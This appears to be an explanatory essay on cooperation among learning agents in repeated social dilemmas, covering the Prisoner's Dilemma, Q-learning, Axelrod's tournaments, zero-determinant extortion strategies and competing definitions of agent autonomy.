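# Autonomy and Cooperation in Learning Multi-Agent Systems

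## Repeated dilemmas, strategies and learning agents

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-making agents that act in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect what the others can do or earn. The agents may be warehouse robots, self-driving cars, or programs that set prices for competing shops. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these systems by how the agents' rewards are related. In team systems, the agents share a single reward. In competitive systems, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive systems, each agent has its own reward, and its interests partly match and partly oppose those of its co-players, the other agents in the interaction.

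Mixed motives make cooperation hard even when everyone would benefit from it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a cooperation problem as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but not easily. In one example, a car in busy traffic needs to cross several lanes. A second car would make room, but only if the first commits to moving along rather than staying in its lane. As the paper points out, machine agents will often act on behalf of particular people, so when one car gives way, its passenger loses a few seconds.

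A social dilemma is a stricter case in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Most of the theory is based on two small games.

### A single encounter

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one common set of payoffs, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
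|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the co-player defects. Because defecting earns more in both cases, each player defects and gets 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025), a player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, and need not form any view of how rational the other player is.

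A strategy is a rule that determines what an agent does after each possible history of play. Machine learning researchers call it a policy. In a single encounter there is no history, so a strategy is just a move, or a probability for each move. A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

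The donation game has the same structure in a simpler form. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the co-player a benefit b, where b is larger than c, and a defector does nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by exactly c, whatever the other player does, whereas in the table above it lowers it by 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Theorists like this regularity because it lets them express the severity of the dilemma as a single ratio, c/b.

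### Repetition and the folk theorem

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the dilemma at the RAND Corporation, tested it in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, the players seemed to grow more cooperative over time, and John Nash objected that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from one round.

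In a repeated game, a player can respond to a co-player's past moves, rewarding cooperation by cooperating later and punishing defection by defecting later. A strategy must therefore specify a move for every history that might arise, so the number of possible strategies becomes enormous.

How much this helps depends on whether the players know when the game ends. If both know that round 100 is the last, they defect in it because nothing they do there can be rewarded or punished later. Their choices in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and players who follow this reasoning all the way back defect from the start. People do not behave this way in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds.

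Theorists therefore usually set no final round. They include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values future reward relative to present reward. A payoff one round ahead is multiplied by γ, and a payoff two rounds ahead by γ². The arithmetic is the same if γ instead stands for the chance that another round follows the present one, in which case the game lasts ten rounds on average at γ = 0.9.

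Grim trigger is a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against it, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that defects at once earns 5 and then, at best, 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). The two totals are equal at γ = 1/2, and cooperation is the best response when γ is higher. At γ = 0.9, for example, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14, while at γ = 0.3 the totals are about 4.3 and 5.4. In the donation game, the same calculation puts the break-even point at c/b, so with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is the best response when γ is above one third.

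The general result behind such calculations is the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state and extend in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the floor is 1, because a player can always defect. Under the theorem, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its floor can arise in some Nash equilibrium, provided the players discount the future little enough. In the proof, the players follow a pattern that yields those averages, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its floor from then on. A patient player loses more from this than it could gain by a single departure.

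Punishing forever also hurts the punisher, who might prefer to stop. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the folk theorem still holds in two-player games when players punish for a limited number of rounds and a player who fails to carry out the punishment is punished in turn.

The theorem establishes that cooperation is possible between self-interested players, but so are many other outcomes. Suppose Ann alternates between cooperating and defecting while Bob cooperates every time, with permanent mutual defection as the penalty if either breaks the pattern. Ann averages 4 a round and Bob 1.5. At γ = 0.9 neither gains by breaking the pattern, because even Bob would do worse with the 1 a round he would get from mutual defection. This pattern is therefore an equilibrium, and so are permanent mutual defection and permanent mutual cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for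 any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate mutually in exactly that fraction of rounds. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria will occur, or describe how players who start with no shared plan would reach any of them. Explaining that requires an account of how agents come by their strategies.

### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning is one such account. It is learning by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. In Q-learning, a well-known method, the agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of situation and action. The number, called a Q-value, estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that situation and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent corrects the relevant entry:

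new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward just received, and best Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the table for the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma above with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and remembers only the previous round, in which both players cooperated. For that situation, its table holds 20.0 for defecting and 19.6 for cooperating, so it defects. The co-player cooperates again and the agent collects 5. In the next situation, where the agent has just defected on a cooperator, its best estimate is 10, the value of endless mutual defection at 1 a round. The term in square brackets is therefore 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and the new estimate for defecting is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 14 = 19.4. Although the agent has just earned the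 highest payoff in the game, its estimate for defecting is now below its estimate for cooperating, because defecting led to a situation with a low estimated value. The agent will therefore cooperate the next time both players have just cooperated.

An agent that always took the action with the higher value in its table might never find out that the other had become better, so Q-learners usually explore by choosing at random with some small probability. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study two such agents that each remember one round. There are four possible situations and two actions, so each agent's table implies one of 16 strategies, and together the agents can be in any of 256 combinations. Only three of these are equilibria, and in each of them both agents use the same strategy: constant defection, grim trigger, or win-stay,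 lose-shift, under which an agent repeats a move that brought a high payoff and changes one that brought a low payoff. This is far fewer equilibria than the folk theorem allows, but the agents can still end up defecting. When exploration never stops, they keep moving from one combination to another, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time they spend cooperating.

Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learner converges to the correct values if the probabilities in its environment stay constant and α follows a suitable schedule. The proof fails when the co-player also learns, because the other agents are part of each agent's environment, which changes when they revise their strategies. This problem is called non-stationarity. In the example above, the estimate for defecting was falling towards 14 because the agent expected retaliation. If the co-player then learns from its own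 rewards to keep cooperating after a defection, permanent defection against it would be worth 50, but the agent's table would still hold a value close to 14. If the agent discovers and exploits this, the co-player's rewards fall sharply and it learns to defect again, which makes the agent's new estimate outdated too.

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for coping with these moving targets. The simplest approach is to ignore the problem and let every agent learn as if it were alone, but Du and colleagues report that this hurts performance. They also note a dissenting argument that, under some conditions, a growing number of learners can push agents out of mediocre behavior they would otherwise never leave. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several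 studies in which learning agents frequently failed to solve the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and drifted into defection.

### Kinds of agent and kinds of human direction

Three kinds of agent recur in this literature. An unconditional agent follows a rule that ignores the co-player. For example, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 every round against a constant defector. A reactive agent responds to the co-player's moves by a rule that never changes. The standard example is tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the co-player's previous move. An adaptive agent, such as a Q-learner, revises its rule based on experience. Unconditional and reactive agents both have fixed strategies, even though a reactive agent's moves can change in response to the co-player's.

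A fixed strategy can easily be mistaken for a learning one. A program called Adaptive Pavlov won a tournament in the 2000s by playing tit-for-tat for six rounds, inferring from the replies which familiar strategy it faced, and then switching to the best response to that strategy. Despite the name, its strategy was fixed, since its designer had prepared every response in advance. A Q-learner's update formula never changes either, so the boundary is less sharp than the labels suggest. But a Q-learner builds its responses from the rewards it receives, so the same program can learn to cooperate with one group of agents and defect against another without anyone having written either strategy.

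The Cooperative AI Foundation's online course unit *Cooperative Agents* distinguishes static agents, which stop developing once deployed, from agents that keep learning in deployment. A static agent may have learned everything it does during training, but its co-players still face a fixed strategy. They can search for a best response and expect it to keep working, which they cannot expect against an agent that is still learning.

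People direct all of these agents, in different ways. Take a program that sets prices for a shop. The owner decides that it should pursue profit. An engineer writes the pricing rule, or else writes a learning rule and leaves the prices to it. A manager may watch the program at work and overrule it when a price looks wrong. These are three separate interventions: setting the goal, writing the rule, and stepping in during play. Taking the manager away leaves the other two in place. (Cooperation is not always welcome to outsiders, either. Meylahn and Schäfer take up the subject because pricing programs that learn to cooperate with one another may keep prices high at the customers' expense.)

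Humans can also direct agents through settings that do not look like instructions, such as the discount factor an engineer chooses for a Q-learner. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, no cooperative equilibrium exists if both agents have a discount factor of 0.3, but at least one exists if both have 0.4. That one setting determines a good deal about how the agents can end up, even though nobody tells them whether to cooperate and nobody interferes while they play.

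If an agent cooperates because it follows a fixed cooperative rule, can its cooperation count as an autonomous choice? How can agents that keep learning while they interact sustain cooperation despite exploiters and changing circumstances, without a person guiding each step?

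## How fixed cooperative strategies work and where they fail

Most well-known fixed strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depend only on the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so each such strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome. The five strategies below all open by cooperating, and the table gives their probabilities of cooperating after each outcome.

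| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the co-player defected | After only the player itself defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Grim trigger** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If neither player makes a mistake, any two of these strategies cooperate in every round and earn 3 each. They differ in how they treat a defector and in what happens after an error.

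Against a constant defector, a player who always cooperates loses every round. Grim trigger loses only the first round, and both players get 1 in each round after that, but it never cooperates again, whatever the co-player does later. Tit-for-tat also loses only the first round, but it cooperates again as soon as the co-player does.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections, in this version one in three. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that is the most it can forgive without making defection profitable. A co-player that defects once gains 2, by earning 5 instead of 3. If it then goes back to cooperating, it meets retaliation two times out of three and earns 0 instead of 3, for an average loss of 2, which cancels the gain. If the strategy forgave more often, a patient co-player would profit from defecting now and then.

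Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Like tit-for-tat, it stops cooperating when a co-player defects on it. But *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a tit-for-tat player who is defecting returns to cooperation when the co-player cooperates, whereas a win-stay, lose-shift player returns when the co-player defects.

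### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament to find out which strategy does best. Experts on game theory submitted 14 programs. Each played a 200-round game against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, written by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won. It averaged 504 points a game, where unbroken mutual cooperation would have brought 600. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect (except, in some cases, in the last few moves). The lowest of the eight averaged 472 points, and the best of the others averaged 401.

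Axelrod published an analysis of the first tournament and invited entries for a second. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that the 62 entrants could draw on the first tournament's results, but this time they did not know when a game would end. The rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, although Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Only Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, and it won again.

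Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, attributes four properties to successful strategies. They avoid unnecessary conflict by cooperating as long as the co-player does, respond to an uncalled-for defection, forgive after responding, and behave clearly enough for the co-player to recognise and adapt to their pattern. The need for a prompt response surprised him. "I came to this project believing one should be slow to anger," he writes, but a player who waits lets the co-player conclude that defection works. He also advises against envy. Tit-for-tat never scores more than its co-player in any game, because it defects only after the co-player has, but it came first overall by getting many different programs to cooperate.

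The more the result depended on the particular entries, the less these lessons apply beyond the two tournaments. Axelrod noticed that a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. One of its new opponents, Tester, defected on the first move and then on every other move if the other program didn't retaliate. Maynard Smith's program never retaliated because Tester never defected against it twice in a row.

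Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that much of tit-for-tat's lead in the first tournament came from its games with a program called Downing. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the author of tit-for-tat.) Downing estimated how its co-player responded to cooperation and to defection, then chose whatever would score the most points. It began by assuming that co-players were unresponsive, so it opened with two defections. Tit-for-tat's quick replies corrected that estimate, and the two then cooperated for nearly the whole game, giving tit-for-tat 597 points. Six of the other seven nice programs got between 158 and 309 from Downing. If tit-for-tat had got 250 from Downing, it would have finished fourth.

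Rapoport and colleagues also replayed the tournament in two stages, splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 possible splits, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, against 30% for the program by Tideman and Chieruzzi that had originally come second. Nice programs still won 99.7% of these tournaments, so the results support not defecting first more strongly than they support tit-for-tat in particular. Rapoport and colleagues also ranked programs by how many co-players they outscored, which put tit-for-tat last. This is a weaker objection, because no co-player can outscore a constant defector, so counting wins favours behaviour that leaves everyone with a payoff of 1.

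In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times using the entries' surviving code. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Most of the rest went to an entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape mutual retaliation and checks every 25 moves whether its co-player looks random or hostile. Borufsen might have won in 1980 with different random numbers. The program that originally came second dropped to 12th, and Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code that may have affected the published result.

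The original programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, partly because many entrants had designed them to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Adding between one and four newer strategies did little harm to tit-for-tat, which still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. With all 209 added, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat finished below it.

Eleven of those 16 places went to strategies produced by training rather than written by a person. The training methods were like those in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017), in which a computer varies a strategy and keeps the versions that score best against more than 170 opponents. The trained strategies cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker programs. More recently, *A multi-agent reinforcement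 learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* used learning agents to find a reciprocal strategy that looks back two rounds and outperforms a wide range of others. These strategies also stay fixed once training ends, and they suit the opponents they trained against. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of different types and found none that did well in all of them.

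### One mistaken defection

Axelrod's programs always executed their moves correctly, but real agents sometimes don't, because a message gets lost or a sensor misreads what the other agent did. Suppose players A and B have been cooperating until A defects by mistake in round 3. The table shows what happens next if both play tit-for-tat, and if both play win-stay, lose-shift. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

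| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat, A** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| **Tit-for-tat, B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift, A** | C | C | D (mistake) | D | C | C | C |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift, B** | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

In round 4 the tit-for-tat player B copies A's defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 5 and keep alternating, each punishing the other in turn. Each earns 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end this. If the player due to defect cooperates instead, both are cooperating again. If the player due to cooperate defects, both defect until another mistake. Over a long game with occasional errors, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation.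 That averages 2.25 a round, the same as two players who toss a coin for every move, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also notes.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover quickly. After round 3, A has earned 5 and repeats its defection, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both get 1 in round 4, so both switch, and they cooperate again from round 5. Generous tit-for-tat also recovers, but it takes longer and depends on chance. If the probability of forgiveness is one third, the players exchange two retaliations on average before one of them forgives a defection. Two grim trigger players are both defecting permanently within two rounds of the mistake.

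Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would flip. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. They add that the comparison is a little unfair, because entrants who had expected errors would probably have written programs to handle them.

Win-stay, lose-shift has another advantage in a population where strategies compete. After an accidental defection against someone who always cooperates, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. This harms the unconditional cooperator but prevents such players from spreading. Tit-for-tat does not distinguish unconditional cooperators from other tit-for-tat players, so unconditional cooperators can multiply in a tit-for-tat population, and defectors can easily exploit them. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak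 and Sigmund simulated populations of changing strategies and were surprised by how well win-stay, lose-shift did.

Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a constant defector. The player cooperates and earns 0, so it switches. It then defects and earns 1, which also counts as a loss, so it switches back. *The Pavlov Strategy* notes that the strategy cooperates with such co-players half the time. It averages 0.5 per round, while tit-for-tat would earn 1 in every round but the first. The defector alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. With these payoffs, even a very patient co-player has no reason to prefer cooperation with a win-stay, lose-shift player.

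In the donation game, a player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift gets the benefit b every other round, an average of b/2. Mutual cooperation gives each player b minus the cost c, which is better when b is more than twice c. This fits the finding in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* that win-stay, lose-shift withstands evolutionary competition if the benefit is large enough relative to the cost and errors are rare. The same paper shows that this result depends on both players moving at once. If they take turns and sometimes make errors, every stable cooperative strategy that uses only the previous round has to randomise, returning to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate.

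### Zero-determinant strategies and extortion

For three decades most researchers assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair division on a co-player who was free to respond. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. They showed that a player, say Ann, can choose her four probabilities so that her long-run average score and Bob's satisfy an equation of the form

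A × Ann's score + B × Bob's score + K = 0

whatever Bob does. Ann picks the constants A, B and K, within limits. If she sets A to zero, she fixes Bob's average score at any value she likes between 1 and 3, though she can never fix her own in this way. Bob gains nothing by remembering more rounds than Ann does.

With other constants, Ann can practise extortion. Each player can count on 1 a round from mutual defection, so call anything above 1 a surplus. In Press and Dyson's example, Ann arranges for her surplus to be three times Bob's:

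Ann's score − 1 = 3 × (Bob's score − 1)

She does this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after Bob alone defects, 7/26 after she alone defects, and 0 after mutual defection. Press and Dyson prove that this works by showing that a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of the players' probabilities and payoffs, equals zero, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies. A simpler proof for this example starts by counting a cooperative move by Ann as 1 and a defection as 0, and comparing each move with her chance of cooperating in the next round.

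| Last round (Ann, Bob) | Ann's chance of cooperating next | Change from her last move | Ann's surplus minus 3 × Bob's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C, C** | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| **C, D** | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| **D, C** | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| **D, D** | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Over a long game the changes in the third column must average zero, because Ann's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so the last column also averages zero. That means Ann's average surplus is three times Bob's. Bob's moves affect how often each row occurs, but not the relation between the columns.

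If Bob always defects, play settles into mutual defection and both get 1. The more he cooperates, the better he does, and Ann's gain above 1 is three times his. His best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives him about 1.91 and Ann about 3.73. Ann can't raise her multiple too far, because Bob's best score falls towards 1 as it rises, giving him less reason to cooperate. With a multiple of 1, the same method can produce tit-for-tat, which forces the two scores to be equal.

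Press and Dyson then consider a Bob who adjusts his strategy in small steps, keeping whatever raises his own score without asking why Ann plays as she does. In all of their many simulations, Bob ended up at the point that was best for Ann. When she demanded five times Bob's surplus, she earned 3.94 and he earned 1.59. An agent that learns this way therefore scores lower than its fixed opponent, even though each step improves its own score.

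If Bob realises that Ann chose her strategy and might change it, he can also refuse to cooperate until she asks for less, although this lowers both their scores. Press and Dyson compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Refusal works only if Ann is paying attention, because she won't change her strategy if she has left it running unattended.

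People seem to respond to this difference. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against extortionate and generous computer programs. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and the participants knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

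### When extortion spreads and when generosity wins

An extortioner does well against co-players who give in, but a strategy that spreads through a population increasingly meets copies of itself. When two extortioners play each other, each enforces a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both score 1. Axelrod saw a similar pattern when he simulated repeated rounds of his second tournament, with more successful programs making up a growing share of the field. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice, gained ground for about 200 generations. By then the weaker programs it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth generation it had disappeared too.

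Generous strategies avoid this problem. A generous zero-determinant player links the two players' scores so that if they fall below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, its own falls further. For example, if the co-player averages 2.8, the generous player might average 2.6. It never outscores its co-player, but two such players earn 3 each. In simulations and mathematical studies of evolving populations, these strategies resist invasion by uncooperative zero-determinant strategies, and selection favours them when every kind of strategy can arise. Under some conditions they do better than win-stay, lose-shift. A generous zero-determinant strategy also won a tournament in which Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies, including several zero-determinant ones, to the field from Axelrod's second tournament. Borufsen's program came second and generous tit-for-tat third, while the other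 zero-determinant strategies finished lower.

Extortion can survive in some populations, depending on who meets whom and how players change strategy. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) simulates players who interact only with their neighbours in a network, using five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, and extortion. When players copied neighbours who were doing better, extortion and unconditional cooperation both died out, whatever the payoffs. When players switched to a strategy that would earn a higher payoff against their current neighbours, all five could coexist if the temptation to defect was large or if some players had many more neighbours than others.

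The second result comes about in stages. Defectors first appear among the win-stay, lose-shift players, whom they can exploit. Extortioners and tit-for-tat players then spread among the defectors by chance, since all three strategies soon settle into mutual defection and earn the same 1 a round. Unconditional cooperators can then spread among the extortioners, because cooperating is the best reply to extortion. A player who looks for the best reply to an extortioner will therefore cooperate, while one who copies the extortioner will end up in mutual defection with it.

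Rewards from outside the game can also keep extortion going. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* finds that a co-player's resistance does not make extortioners stop extorting when they receive a bonus for being more competitive. A firm creates the same incentive when it pays its negotiators for beating the other side rather than for the value of the deal.

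### What a fixed rule buys and what it costs

Other agents benefit from knowing which of these rules an agent follows. *Evolutionary games on graphs* observes that tit-for-tat is easy to identify and predict, so the best response is to cooperate always. Downing's games with tit-for-tat show that this works even for a program that begins with the wrong expectation. The co-player needs only to see that tit-for-tat returns both cooperation and defection, and to expect it to keep doing so. It does not need to trust the tit-for-tat player or know its goals. A predictable rule can still be unfair, because extortion relies on the same predictability. Bob gives in to Ann because he can see that she will not change.

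Fixed cooperative strategies can fail when the co-player or the payoffs change. Du and colleagues point out that unfamiliar partners may follow different conventions, so agents need the flexibility to adapt. Even two generous agents can fail to cooperate if one expects to take turns and the other expects them to move at the same time. Fixed strategies also differ in whether agents that keep learning will keep using them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that win-stay, lose-shift can be stable under such learning, while tit-for-tat is not.

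A fixed rule that works well under one set of payoffs can fail when the payoffs change. For example, generous tit-for-tat might forgive half of all defections in a donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1. A co-player that defects once saves 1 but loses 1.5 on average, because half the time it misses out on a benefit of 3, so defecting leaves it worse off. If the benefit falls to 1.5, the expected loss is only 0.75, and a co-player that looks for the best response will start to defect. Forgiving at most a third of defections would remove the incentive to defect, but the generous player keeps forgiving half until someone rewrites its rule.

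## What autonomy means for an artificial agent

Researchers use "autonomy" in at least five senses, and a program's cooperation can be autonomous in one sense but not in another. For example, a program with a fixed rule of forgiving half of all defections can play thousands of rounds without help. Many engineers would call it autonomous for that reason, but others would not, because a person decided in advance everything it does.

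Four examples help compare the definitions: a thermostat that controls an air conditioner, a program that plays tit-for-tat, a trained policy that no longer changes, and a Q-learner that keeps updating its table while it plays.

### Operating without intervention

The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* defines an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without human intervention. All four examples meet this definition as long as no human intervenes. Barber, Goel and Martin define autonomy more strictly, excluding intervention by any other agent, human or not, in decisions about how to pursue a goal.

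Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, turn this idea into a number. They begin with an environment, a set of goal states and a time limit. An agent's behaviour potential is the set of all trajectories, or sequences of states, that its algorithm can produce from any starting state within the time limit. Its success potential is the set of those trajectories that pass through a goal state. The fulfilment ratio compares the two:

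fulfilment = size of success potential / size of behaviour potential

An agent with a ratio of 1 reaches its goal from every starting state without help. The lower the ratio, the more often it needs help.

In the main example, a thermostat controls an air conditioner in a room with no heater. The room starts anywhere between −30 and 30°C, and the goal is to have it at or below a chosen temperature within 20 minutes. A room that is already cool enough meets the goal at once. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, every warmer room meets it too, and the ratio is 1. For a chosen temperature of 20°C, the air conditioner has to cool the room by half a degree a minute to get it down from 30°C in time. If it cools by only a quarter of a degree a minute, every start above 25°C fails. With all starting temperatures weighted equally, the ratio is then 55/60, or about 0.92.

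The ratio also depends on what the owner wants. Suppose it is freezing outside and the owner wants the room between 19 and 20°C. Even with a powerful air conditioner, every start below 19°C now fails. The ratio drops to 11/60, or about 0.18, although the thermostat still follows the same rule.

Frozen policies can score anywhere on this scale. Goodrich and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with narrow gaps between walls. When the robot moved in its intended direction 90% of the time and its policy was computed with a discount factor of 0.999, it reached the far corner in all 50 runs. When it moved as intended only 40% of the time and the discount factor was 0.9, it never arrived, because its policy kept it in the open area near the start, away from walls it might hit. It also had only 40 steps instead of 60. Both policies were optimal for their settings, so a ratio of 0 doesn't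 necessarily mean that the policy was badly computed.

Suppose tit-for-tat's goal is never to fall more than five points behind its co-player. With the usual payoffs it always succeeds, so its ratio is 1. If the goal is instead mutual cooperation within ten rounds, and the co-player is equally likely to be an unconditional cooperator, another tit-for-tat player, a grim trigger player or a constant defector, the ratio is 0.75, because the program fails against the defector however reliably it runs. In a social dilemma, then, a low ratio may reflect the co-players' behaviour more than the agent's.

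Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio of 1 is a limited achievement, since their thermostat needs no human input but has few interesting behaviours. They therefore rank capability separately, giving one robot a higher level of autonomy than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in some further cases. Oddly, relying on someone else then raises a robot's level of autonomy, because a robot that receives navigation advice from a person succeeds more often.

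Critics might also object that an autonomous agent should choose its own goals. Goodrich and colleagues reply that an agent can choose goals only by using some algorithm, and that their measures apply to that algorithm too. But to calculate the algorithm's success potential, someone must first decide which choices of goal count as successes.

### Relying on one's own experience

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They imagine a clockmaker who knows that a clock's owner will travel to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to change the time on arrival. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. In a footnote, they distinguish this sense from the weaker one of not being under a human's immediate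 control.

They also consider an agent that looks up every action in a table its designer has filled in. A table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, but they say the agent would have no autonomy even if someone could build the table. Tit-for-tat needs only three entries, one for the opening move and one for each move the co-player might have just made. The thermostat needs two. Both respond to what they sense, but their designers worked out every response in advance.

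The frozen policy is harder to classify. Its behaviour came from experience during training, and a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* notes that enough experience can make a rational agent's behaviour effectively independent of its prior knowledge. But once frozen, the policy can no longer correct what it learned. The same edition describes the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and then goes inside to check the burrow. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away meanwhile, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. A policy trained among reciprocators could similarly keep repeating what it learned if exploiters replaced them.

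The Q-learner becomes autonomous in this sense only gradually. Before it has played, its behaviour comes from the starting values its designer chose, or from chance. Russell and Norvig think it reasonable to give an artificial agent some initial knowledge, just as evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive until they can learn for themselves.

Someone else can also control what a learner experiences. Press and Dyson's Bob learned from his own experience to give in to the extortioner Ann, but Ann had arranged that experience. Bob was independent of his designer but not of his co-player, a distinction that Russell and Norvig's definition does not make.

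### Autonomous from whom, and about what

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) treats autonomy as a relation. Castelfranchi (2011) defines this relation more fully in a set of slides, where an agent is autonomous from someone or something, in a certain context, with respect to a certain goal or action. For example, a self-driving taxi might be autonomous from its passenger in choosing the route but not the destination.

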